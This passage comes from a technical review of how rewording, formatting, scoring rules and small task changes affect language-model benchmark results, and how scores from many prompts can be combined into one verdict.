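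Combining changes can lower scores far more than any one of them alone. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to MMLU questions and tested Qwen3 8B, a smaller open model. Some pairs lowered its accuracy by about 45 points, and a pair's effect could depend on which change came first. They tested pairs on only one model and one benchmark, so larger models may lose less accuracy.

### When rewording changes the ranking

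A single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. Any reordering counts toward that figure, even a swap between two closely matched models. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, differed by less than two points on the original prompts, so a small shift in either score could swap them.

Spearman's rank correlation gives a better idea of the size of a reshuffle. It is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

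ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With six models, swapping two adjacent ones gives Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.94. In Brittlebench's tests without worked examples, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces beside punctuation, slightly below the value for one such swap. It was 0.67 for padding with quotation marks and 0.63 for padding with line breaks. Padding can reorder the models substantially, but many of the other changes mostly swap models that were nearly tied.

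### When the scoring rule causes the failure

Hua and colleagues tested whether the usual ways of scoring answers exaggerate how sensitive models are to wording. They ran seven models, four open and three commercial, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they used 12 templates that varied the instructions, the labels on the options and how the prompt asked for an answer. They did not choose the templates for their effect on scores, and they turned off random sampling.

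For the multiple-choice questions, they first used likelihood scoring. A program computes the probability the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text, without having the model write anything, and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. This can go wrong if the model would have begun its reply another way, such as with "The correct answer is". Every option may then be very improbable as the next text, and the order of these tiny probabilities may have little to do with the answer the model would have reached.

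They then let the models write their answers and gave each answer to a model judge, along with the question and the correct answer. The judge decided whether the two answers meant the same thing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 0.9027, with a standard deviation of 0.0048.

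The text of *Flaw or Artifact?* also gives 0.17 as the range of Gemma-2's accuracy with a judge, but that cannot be right. For a given standard deviation s, 12 numbers have the widest range R when one lies at each extreme and the other ten lie exactly in the middle. In that case, s² = R²/24. Since s is 0.0048 here, the true range was at most about 0.0048 × √24 ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

The rankings also became more stable. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with likelihood scoring to 0.92 with a judge. On GPQA, the hardest of these multiple-choice tests, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the ranking of the open models was still unstable. With all seven models, the GPQA correlation with a judge was 0.90, perhaps because the commercial models were far enough ahead that a change of template rarely moved them below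 the open ones.

Rule-based scoring can also remedy this problem if it recognises the same answer in different forms. The scoring program for MATH, a set of competition problems, does this by simplifying algebraic expressions before comparing them. The average rank correlation on MATH was 0.96 with both this program and a model judge.

Likelihood scoring can also hide brittleness. Sadrieh points out that an answer still counts as correct if the right option stays slightly more probable than the others, even if a change of wording makes the model write something quite different. The wording of the options matters too. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each option by its most probable paraphrase, which narrowed the gap between several large models' English and Spanish scores.

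### Scoring errors in Brittlebench

Brittlebench lets models reason freely on its multiple-choice questions but requires them to put the final letter inside a marker. The scoring program reads only that letter and doesn't use likelihood scoring. Scoring errors are still possible, because a model that gives the right answer outside the marker gets no credit.

Some scores are well below what guessing would give, probably because the model failed to give answers in the required form. Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.1% when the prompt included worked examples, and padding with quotation marks lowered this to 10.7%. Guessing would give about 25% with four options and 20% with five.

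The maths scores raise a similar suspicion. Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.8% on the original GSM8K problems. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report 82.6% for the older and much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 500 of the same problems. They asked for step-by-step reasoning and used a model to judge the answers. The request for reasoning probably helped, but seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. In Brittlebench, added context raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by 11.8 points, perhaps partly by making the model write its answers in a form that the program could read.

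On HumanEval, damaged words in the prompt lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%, because the models copied the damage into their programs. One wrote "i nt(numbe r)" where it needed "int(number)". The automatic tests were right to reject such code, since it doesn't run, so scoring doesn't explain this drop. Codex similarly tends to follow buggy code with more buggy code. Such a failure is poor evidence that the model could not work out the solution.

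When choosing the success criterion, the evaluator also has to decide whether the format is part of the task. If a company's software reads only the text inside a marker, an answer outside it is useless, and a rule that rejects such answers measures what the company needs to know. The same rule understates the model's capability if the question is whether it knows some chemistry.

The two studies mostly agree where they make similar changes. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions around the question, while Brittlebench's largest losses came from damage to the question or from padding. When Brittlebench used paraphrases without worked examples, the worst kind of paraphrase lowered the six open models' scores by at most 1.2 points, which is consistent with Hua and colleagues' results. The exception is GPT-5, which lost 5.7 points as part of the odd pattern described above.

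### Steady averages and changing answers

As in Song and colleagues' test, an average score can stay the same while many individual answers change. If a model's accuracy is a under one wording and b under another, the share f of questions on which it flips between right and wrong can be anything in this range:

|a − b| ≤ f ≤ min(a + b, 2 − a − b)

Stable averages are strong evidence of stable answers only when accuracy is close to 100% or to zero. A model that scores 50% under both wordings may have given the same answers each time, or it may have got opposite halves of the questions right. If it scores 99% under both, at most 2% of its answers can have changed between right and wrong.

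Hua and colleagues had human annotators mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompt templates. Gemma-2 was either right under every template or wrong under every template on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of the GPQA questions. Across all six benchmarks combined, the figure was 73%.

Hua and colleagues treat these results as evidence that the template matters little, which is reasonable for the average score. With 12 templates, each question has many chances to flip, so a low flip rate per template is enough to produce these figures. If each template independently had a 5% chance of producing the less common result, all 12 would give the same result on about 54% of questions. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can answer a particular GPQA question has much more reason to worry, because the result from one prompt could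 easily be misleading.

Thakur and colleagues found many more flips, although they also used a model judge. They tested eight open models at temperature zero on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording, but it failed at least one rewording of most of those problems (55.2% of the whole set). For another 5.8% of the set, it failed the original but solved at least one rewording.

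A low rate of errors per rewording could again produce most of this. If Phi-4 had a 4.4% chance of failing each of 20 rewordings, independently, it would get all 20 right on only about 41% of the problems it had solved at first, which is close to the actual share. A model can therefore be right on most rewordings and still fail at least one version of most problems.

Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weak models tend to gain more. Much of this is arithmetic, because a model that solves 93 of 100 problems at first can lose 93 but gain only 7. Thakur and colleagues interpret the pattern as a change in how wording affects models as they improve, but it would appear even if each answer had the same small chance of flipping in every model.

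Their rewordings may also be flawed, because a model checked each one but no person checked the results. In one example, Phi-4 has to add the thicknesses of four books. The reworded problem, which the paper prints in shortened form, contains questions such as "What is the thickness of the third book?" but no measurements. Phi-4 replied that it did not have enough information, and Thakur and colleagues counted this as a failure. The reply was correct if the full version also lacks the measurements.

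They repeated the analysis with different models as writer, checker and judge. The average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to between 34% and 36%. This is a large drop given that only the models used for measurement changed, though the ranking of the tested models by fragility hardly changed. The finding that many problems flip seems secure, but the exact rate depends on which models write and check the rewordings.

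### Does one template work best for every question?

If some templates were simply better than others, an evaluator could find a good one and keep using it. Sadrieh tested whether this was true by comparing two gaps. The global gap is the difference between the best and worst templates' average scores on a benchmark. To get the local gap, Sadrieh takes the difference between the best and worst result on each question and averages it over all questions. The share of brittleness that no fixed ranking of templates can explain is then:

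interaction share = 1 − global gap / local gap

If template A works for both of two questions and template B works for neither, the global and local gaps are both 1 and the interaction share is 0. If A works only for question 1 and B works only for question 2, both templates average 50%, so the global gap is 0 and comparing their averages would miss the brittleness. The local gap and the interaction share are both 1 in this second case.

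Sadrieh fine-tuned four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11 benchmarks that were not in their training data. The interaction share averaged 54%. It was above 70% on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, and on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was 15% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, because a few templates did badly on nearly every question. The share was 66% in the smaller Qwen model and 41% in the larger one, but it hardly differed between the two Llama models.

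This helps explain how Hua and colleagues could find steady averages and inconsistent answers in the same data. If each template fails on different questions, the differences largely cancel out in the averages, and replacing one template with another may fix some answers and break about as many.

A high interaction share does not show that particular templates suit particular questions for some lasting reason. If every answer flipped at random, the templates' averages would be nearly equal while the local gap would be large, so the interaction share would be close to 1. An evaluator could make another tiny change to a template and check whether the same questions still fail. If different questions fail, there may be no stable match to find.

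### Newer models and more reasoning

More reasoning seems to go with much more stable scores on at least one difficult test. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from past law school admission tests under three prompts. One simply asked for the answer, one told the model to act as an expert instructor and set out a method, and one allowed only a single-letter reply. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%.

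GPT-5's accuracy is so high that at most 2.6% of its answers can have changed between right and wrong from the first prompt to the second. A small DeepSeek model also had fairly steady averages, at 56.7% and 57.9%, but up to 85% of its answers could have flipped. Ku's result contrasts with GPT-5's losses in Brittlebench, and the amount of reasoning may be part of the cause. But the tests also differ in another way, because Ku changed only the instructions and not the questions.

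Some newer models still behave very differently depending on the prompt. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a task in which GPT-5.4 classified contract clauses by whether they were promises not to sue. It classified 143 of 154 clauses correctly (92.9%) without worked examples in the prompt, but only 83 (53.9%) with them.

GPT-5.4's low score with the examples seems to have come from answering "yes" too often. It answered "yes" 98.7% of the time with the examples and 45.5% without them, although "yes" was correct for only about half of the clauses. The low score was therefore poor evidence that it could not recognise such clauses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 87% with the same examples, so the prompt did not mislead every model. Removing the examples is a larger change than rewording a sentence, but the task stays the same.

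Wording also affects newer models on open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) scores descriptions of imaginary creatures for novelty. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 with the standard prompt and between 3.80 and 6.57 with five rewordings. GPT-6 Astra averaged 3.07 with the standard prompt and between 2.13 and 5.07 with the rewordings. Claude scored higher under four of the six wordings and GPT-6 Astra under the other two. Some of this variation is chance, because each wording had only ten responses. One of the two wordings that favored GPT-6 Astra also describes the creature as having "evolved" on its planet, which may have nudged the models towards particular kinds of creature. It is especially hard to tell whether a rewording has changed the task when there is no correct answer.

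### Why wording might matter

One explanation is that prompts with the same meaning move apart inside the network. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compare a model's internal states for two such prompts, h₀ and h₁. For a small difference between the states, the change in the log probability of the correct next token has an approximate upper limit:

|log p(h₁) − log p(h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log p(h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

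The gradient ∇ log p(h₀) describes how strongly the log probability of the correct token responds to small changes in the internal state. If two prompts produce nearly the same state, the model must give the correct token nearly the same probability. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the states grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, so the answers can differ.

Typing errors changed the internal states most, followed by errors in spacing, capitalization and punctuation, and then paraphrases. Liu and Chu attribute this to the tokenizer, which usually turns a misspelled word into different tokens, while a paraphrase that replaces a word or two leaves most tokens unchanged. This fits Claude's results in Brittlebench, where damaged words lowered scores much more than paraphrases did.

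The rest of the evidence is weaker. A high upper limit allows a large change in the answer but doesn't cause one. Liu and Chu also contrast language models with an image classifier, in which pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through much of the network. But they scaled only the classifier's states to a standard length before measuring distances, so part of the language models' growth to 70 may reflect larger numbers in later layers. They also forced the internal states for two prompts to match at one layer, and sensitivity fell. That supports their account but is not very surprising, because the later layers then received much more similar inputs. All their models had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

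Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look at how words in the question combine to influence the answer. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. If v is the model's score for the correct answer when only certain words are visible, the effect of the combination is:

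I(green, hand) = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

They calculated such effects for every combination of words in a question and its options, then made a minor change to the template. When the answer changed, about half of the important effects switched from helping the correct answer to hurting it, or the reverse. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important effects changed substantially in size or direction. An answer can therefore stay the same because the changes in the process behind it happen to cancel out.

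Across 50 open models, sensitivity by this measure was lower in larger models, in models with supervised fine-tuning and in models that use all their parameters for every token. Worked examples in the prompt also lowered it. But a model can be more stable by this internal measure without giving more stable answers. Sadrieh cites an earlier study in which the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was slightly higher for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (0.156) than for the 7-billion-parameter version (0.133). Worked examples don't always help either. In Brittlebench, padding with quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 16.5 points without examples and by 27.3 points with them, and examples caused GPT-5.4's trouble with the contract clauses.

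Sadrieh looks for the cause in training. When a model trains on several wordings of the same problem, each wording produces its own gradient, which determines how much to raise or lower each parameter. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite signs on 57% of the parameters. Averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. This is less conflict than chance would produce, since gradients with random signs from four wordings would conflict on 87.5% of the parameters.

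To reduce the cancellation, Sadrieh changed how training combines the parameter changes from different wordings. If three wordings produce changes of +3, +2 and −1 for a parameter, the ordinary average is about +1.3. Because the positive changes outweigh the negative one, the new method drops the −1 and averages the other two to get +2.5. It also ignores the smallest changes from each wording. In the two small models in which Sadrieh trained all the parameters, this and a related method nearly halved the variation in results on the same question, with little loss of overall accuracy. Since changing the training reduced the brittleness, this is better evidence than a correlation would be that conflicting gradients cause it, but it doesn't show that they do so in much larger models.

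## What is learned by changing the task itself slightly?

A model that has memorised the answer to a question can answer correctly however the question is reworded. To detect memorisation, an evaluator has to change the problem itself so that the memorised answer becomes wrong but the skill being tested still gives the right one. Harding and Sharadin's first condition relies on such changes. Researchers had already used them for years to look for memorised answers and for shortcuts, which are rules that usually give the right answer without the model doing the task.

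### One problem changed three ways

Suppose a model correctly answers 62 to "Ana picks 28 apples on Friday and 34 on Saturday. How many apples does she have?" An evaluator could change the problem in any of these ways:

| Change | Right answer | Revealing wrong answer | What the wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 becomes 29 | 63 | 62 | The model recalled the old answer |
| "Five of Saturday's apples are rather small" | 62 | 57 | The model uses every number it sees |
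| "All numbers are in base 9" | 63 | 62 | The model adds in base 10 whatever the rule |

Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and the left-hand digit counts nines. In the right-hand column, 8 + 4 makes twelve, which is one nine and three, so we write 3 and carry 1.

If the model gets the first version right, it did not just memorise the answer to this problem, though it may have memorised the sums of all two-digit numbers. Success on the second version shows that it can ignore a number that doesn't matter. The added clause doesn't change the correct answer, so strictly the task is the same, but it also makes a shortcut fail. Success on the third version suggests that the model has a method of adding that it can adapt, unless it has practised base 9 separately. An answer such as 73 would look more like an ordinary slip, since none of the rival explanations predicts it.

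The evaluator must choose numbers for which the explanations predict different answers. The earlier example, 23 + 34, would be useless for the third test because it involves no carrying. The answer is 57 in both bases, so a model that ignored the rule would pass.

### Shortcuts based on word overlap

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied the shortcut mentioned earlier, in which models such as BERT predict whether one sentence follows from another by checking for shared words. A model using this shortcut correctly predicts that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but wrongly predicts that it also follows from "The actor was paid by the judge".

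The models had learned from the MNLI dataset, in which 2,158 examples supported this shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. They generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, and the shortcuts gave the right answer for half of them.

BERT, the strongest of the four models, scored about 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, all four were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer. When it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than 50% accuracy would be, because a model that was merely unable to interpret the sentences would not make nearly all its mistakes in the same direction.

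BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, even though earlier research suggested that it could tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore blamed the training data more than the design of the models. When they added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, most of the failures disappeared. But the models may have learned new shortcuts. In one experiment, the only passive sentences in the added examples were ones from which the conclusion did not follow, and BERT then scored 0% on passive sentences from which it did.

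These results are from 2019 and tell us little about current models, which learn from far more varied text.

### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2. The models had to add in bases other than 10, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and write programs in "ThonPy", an invented version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0.

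A model might fail such a test because it has not understood the new rule. To check this, Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question whose answer depends on the rule. For addition, they asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 30 comes after 28. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent. GPT-4 used step-by-step reasoning in both addition tests.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
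|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100 | 91.0 | 100 |
| Adding, no worked examples | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Adding, 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 usually understood the number base but often failed to add in it. Claude correctly named the next number in base 9 only 47.5% of the time, so it may have scored about 1% on base-9 addition partly because it didn't understand how base 9 works.

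Sixteen worked examples reduced GPT-4's accuracy gap between base-10 and base-9 addition from about 60 points to 11.5, and removed the gap for base 8. A prompt could therefore fix much of the original failure. The examples may have taught GPT-4 part of the method, but they could not have given it the answers, because each new sum has its own answer.

In chess, GPT-4 judged 87.8% of ordinary four-move openings correctly. With the knights and bishops swapped, it judged 53.6% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. It still answered every question about the new starting positions correctly.

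GPT-4's score on the HumanEval programming problems fell from 87.4% in Python to 68.2% in ThonPy. This drop understates the effect of the change, because ordinary Python solutions to many of the problems also work in ThonPy. On the problems where they don't, GPT-4's score fell from 82.5% to 40.5%.

Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and memorisation can coexist in one model. That fits the results well, but all four models date from 2023, and the gaps may be much larger or smaller today.

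### New versions of old maths problems

GSM8K's school maths problems have been public since 2021, so models may have seen the answers during training. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It also includes harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that looks relevant but isn't. The table gives percentage scores for four of the 25 models tested.

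| | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. The results with new names and numbers give little support to this claim. GPT-4o scored almost the same as before, and most of the better models lost less than ten points.

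They also stress how much scores varied between the 50 sets of new problems. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, though the standard deviation was only 2.99 points. If the model's results on the 100 questions in a set are independent, this implies that it gets one of two versions of the same question right and the other wrong about 18% of the time (2 × 100 × 0.0299²). For GPT-4o the figure is about 7%. Gemma's answers to individual questions were therefore fairly unstable, even though its average fell by only eight points.

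Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models, using a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others. They found a significant change in only 8. The scores of the other 12 may still have dropped. With only 100 original questions, a score of 87% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the test could easily miss a real drop of a few points.

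They also found that the new problems contain larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem, so one more digit adds about 1 to the total. After they adjusted for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

To find out why the eight models did worse, Długosz and colleagues tried four other prompts. Two of them asked for a short Python program, so that a computer would do the arithmetic instead of the model. Phi-2, an older model, still did worse on the new problems when it had to answer in ordinary language, but not when it could write a program, probably because it had trouble with the larger numbers. Gemma 2B no longer did worse when the prompt made it list the known quantities before solving the problem, which suggests that it had been losing track of them. For Gemma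 2 9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training, though they could not rule out sensitivity to the format of the prompt.

Small models still lose accuracy on the new versions. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.9%, and 79.6% after training focused on how the quantities in a problem are related. For stronger models, changing names and numbers already lowered accuracy only slightly in 2024.

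Researchers have also altered competition problems. Golsefid describes MATH-Perturb, a 2025 test that compares simple changes with hard ones. Golsefid also describes a 2024 study that retested models on new school problems and attributed part of their drop in performance to memorisation. Simple changes test memorisation better, because a drop after a hard change may only mean that the new problem is more difficult.

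Regenerated problems can lose their value as tests if developers train models on them. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses the GSM-Symbolic templates as a task in research on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good outputs. A model trained on thousands of problems from a template may do well on new problems from that template even if it cannot solve other kinds of problems.

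Memorised answers cannot explain some of what the strongest models do now. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Pro improved on the best published results for two mathematical problems and found a formula for a third. The model could not have memorised these results, because nobody had found them before. They don't show how often an irrelevant clause in a school problem would mislead it.

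### Why irrelevant clauses mislead models

In one of Mirzadeh and colleagues' problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Some of the other clauses are less clearly irrelevant. In one problem, the solver must find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The donation is not supposed to affect the answer, but o1-preview and o1-mini counted only the food that was left. A person might well do the same, because every number in a school problem usually matters.

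Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release these problems, so Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, wrote their own, along with several comparison versions. Llama 3.3 70B scored as follows with step-by-step reasoning:

| Added to the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% |
| A harmless clause without numbers | 94.1% |
| A harmless clause with the same numbers as the misleading one | 89.8% |
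| A misleading clause | 78.0% |
| A condition that requires another calculation | 91.2% |

The model lost 17 points with the misleading clause, about one from the extra text, four from the extra numbers and twelve from what the clause seemed to imply. Adding a real calculation lowered its score by less than four points, so greater length or complexity is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Qu and Gomes traced many of the failures to the layers where the network seems to choose which operations to perform. They identified 134 attention heads (components that pass information between parts of the text) whose response to the misleading clause tended to counteract the mistake. Doubling these heads' output corrected 51% of the wrong answers, while doing the same to a similar number of heads elsewhere in the network corrected 19%. This suggests that the network already had much of what it needed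 to solve these problems. Chen and colleagues' definition of a capability allows "model surgery" that draws on what is already in a model, so under that definition the result is evidence of a capability that the clause had hidden.

Stronger models may have less trouble with irrelevant text. Golsefid added irrelevant sentences to the same 100 school problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues used, and the additions hardly affected o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. But those sentences may have been less misleading than the one about small kiwis.

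### Finding security flaws in altered code

An evaluator can change almost all of a program's text without changing what the program does. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, did this to 100 small programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a standard collection for testing tools that look for security flaws. They removed comments and names that gave away the answer, then applied edits such as renaming variables and adding code that has no effect. They kept the lines that caused the flaw the same, and checked that every program still compiled and behaved as before.

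Each of the ten models tested got credit for finding a flaw only if it also identified the cause. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of flaws found with the share of reported flaws that were correct. Some prompts also specified the type of flaw to look for.

| | No hint, original | No hint, altered | Hint, original | Hint, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
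| Grok-4 | 69.2 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| Average of all ten | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |

Without a hint, the edits halved the average score. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on superficial features of the code. The results with a hint suggest that the failure is more limited, at least for the best models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0 on the altered programs with a hint, so it could still explain most of the flaws. Its main difficulty without the hint may have been deciding where to look. The useless code also gave the models more to read, and Lu and colleagues did not measure the effect of each edit separately.

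They also paired 114 real flaws with the patched versions of the same programs. A patch may alter only a few lines, but it changes the correct answer from "vulnerable" to "safe". Even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 explained the flaw correctly and also judged the patched version correctly in fewer than 30% of the pairs.

The 30% figure for getting both versions right is a share of all pairs, including those in which the model never found the flaw. It therefore doesn't support Lu and colleagues' claim that models which find a flaw fail to understand the patch more than 70% of the time. For example, if a model explained half of the flaws and got both versions right in 30% of pairs, it was right about the patch in 60% of the cases where it found the flaw.

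Across all the models and prompts, 725 of the 2,394 correct verdicts on real code (30.3%) also came with wrong explanations. In a separate example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a harmless line and described the faulty line as "good practice". A developer who followed its advice would have left the flaw in place. GPT-5 graded the explanations and agreed with human experts about 95% of the time on a sample, so the grading is probably reliable enough to support the overall finding. All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier.

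### Is the altered task simply harder?

Any of these drops might show only that the new task is harder. People also do worse on unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks; for example, most adults would be slow to add in base 9. Wu and colleagues expect that people would succeed given enough time, but they did not test anyone.

They also accept that some of their altered tasks may be harder. In one, the model has to name a particular note of a well-known tune in a new key. If it first recalls the note in the usual key and then converts it, it can make a mistake at either step. GPT-4 scored 64.3% in the usual key and 44.9% in the others. It also correctly named notes of the new scales 94.3% of the time. If converting a note were about as easy as naming one in a scale, we would expect a score of about 61% (0.643 × 0.943) in the other keys, so the extra step would explain only a small part of the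 drop. The estimate is rough, since conversion is probably harder than that and there were only 56 questions in the usual key.

A cleaner comparison is between addition in base 8 and in base 9, two unfamiliar tasks that are about equally hard, although base 8 appears in text much more often. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. Familiarity is the most likely reason for such a large gap.

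GPT-4 added four-digit numbers in base 10 correctly 83.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 38.6% for two-digit numbers in base 9. The base-10 problems had twice as many columns to add, so length and carrying alone cannot explain the low score in base 9.

Another approach is to keep the number of operations in a problem the same while changing its other features. An evaluator could do this with iGSM, a program described in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) that generates school maths problems with a chosen number of operations. Some versions could still be harder than others, since some operations are more difficult, but not because they require more operations.

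Human results can also help show whether a lower score reflects a harder task, especially if they are broken down by type of mistake. On HANS, online workers averaged 76%, compared with 92% for the same population on MNLI in another study, so HANS was harder for people too. But they scored about the same when the conclusion followed from the premise (75%) as when it did not (77%), while the models were nearly perfect when it followed and close to zero when it did not. Greater difficulty can explain people's lower scores on HANS, but not the models' one-sided mistakes. Three language experts averaged 97%, which shows that most of the questions had clear answers.

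### What a partial drop supports

Even a large drop can leave much of the original success unexplained by memorisation. Let A be a model's accuracy on the original problems and A′ its accuracy on the altered ones. Suppose that a share m of its original successes came from memorised answers or shortcuts that no longer work, and that a share s of the other successes survive the added difficulty. Ignoring any problems that the model solves only in their altered form, we have:

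A′ = A(1 − m)s

A drop in accuracy could mean that m is high or that s is low. But s cannot be more than 1, so m is at most 1 − A′/A. For Gemma 2 9B on problems with new names and numbers, this limit is 1 − 79.1/87.0, or about 9%. If the assumptions hold, at least 91% of its original successes did not depend on memorised answers. The model may have memorised general methods for solving such problems, but knowing a method that works for any numbers is much of what we mean by being able to solve them.

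For GPT-4 in base 9, the limit is 61% without worked examples and 12% with them. The 12% limit is a better guide to whether GPT-4 had a method it could adapt, provided the examples did not teach it the method.

The limit is much higher for chess. Guessing gives 50%, and GPT-4 scored 37.8 points above that with the usual setup but only 3.6 points above it with the pieces swapped. As much as 90% of its success above chance could therefore have depended on the usual starting positions. The true share may be lower if the swapped version is harder. Worked examples might have helped show whether it is, but Wu and colleagues tried them only for arithmetic.

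## How should results from many prompts become one verdict?

Testing a model with many prompts produces many scores, but people usually want one answer about what the model can do. That answer depends partly on the rule for combining the scores. If an evaluator reports the best score, "can" means "can under some prompt", as in the orthodox analysis, whereas if they report the worst, it means "can under every prompt".

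### Five scores for the same results

Suppose an evaluator asks two models the same 100 questions using each of ten prompt templates. Model A gets 90% right with one template and 40% with each of the other nine. Model B gets 60% with all ten.

| Score | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | What could an expert who knows the right prompt obtain? | 90% | 60% |
| Mean | How often is the answer right for a user who picks a prompt at random? | 45% | 60% |
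| Worst | What can users rely on, whichever of these prompts they choose? | 40% | 60% |
| Score that 80% of prompts reach | What do most users get, at least? | 40% | 60% |
| Share of prompts scoring 50% or more | How likely is a prompt to be good enough? | 10% | 100% |

The fourth score, a quantile, gives the same kind of information as the fifth. Let F(r) be the share of prompts that score at least r, and let Q(k) be the highest score that at least a share k of the prompts reach. Then Q(k) ≥ r exactly when F(r) ≥ k. With n prompts, the best score is Q(1/n) and the worst is Q(1), so if an evaluator publishes the whole curve of Q, readers can choose which point to use.

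The verdict also depends on the threshold. If the best score must reach 80%, A can do the task and B can't, but the verdicts reverse if the mean must reach 50%. Raising the threshold in the last row from 50% to 70% leaves A at 10% but lowers B from 100% to 0%.

For a dangerous task, the best score matters most, because one person who finds a prompt that works can share it. A company whose customers type their own questions learns more from the mean or a quantile. The worst score matters when a single failure would do great damage or when someone is trying to cause one.

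The mean depends on how the evaluator weights the prompts. If 80% of real users wrote the prompt that suits model A, its average across all users would be 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80%, well above B's 60%. The best and worst scores don't depend on these weights, but they do depend on how many prompts the evaluator tried. Another prompt can raise the best score or lower the worst, but never the reverse, so a report of either should include the number of prompts. Quantiles are less sensitive to this number, and one faulty prompt among many hardly changes them.

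### One prompt for every question, or the best for each

An evaluator can report the highest average from any single prompt, or take the best result on each question and average those. The second figure is never lower, and is often much higher, because a prompt that fails on one question may work on another.

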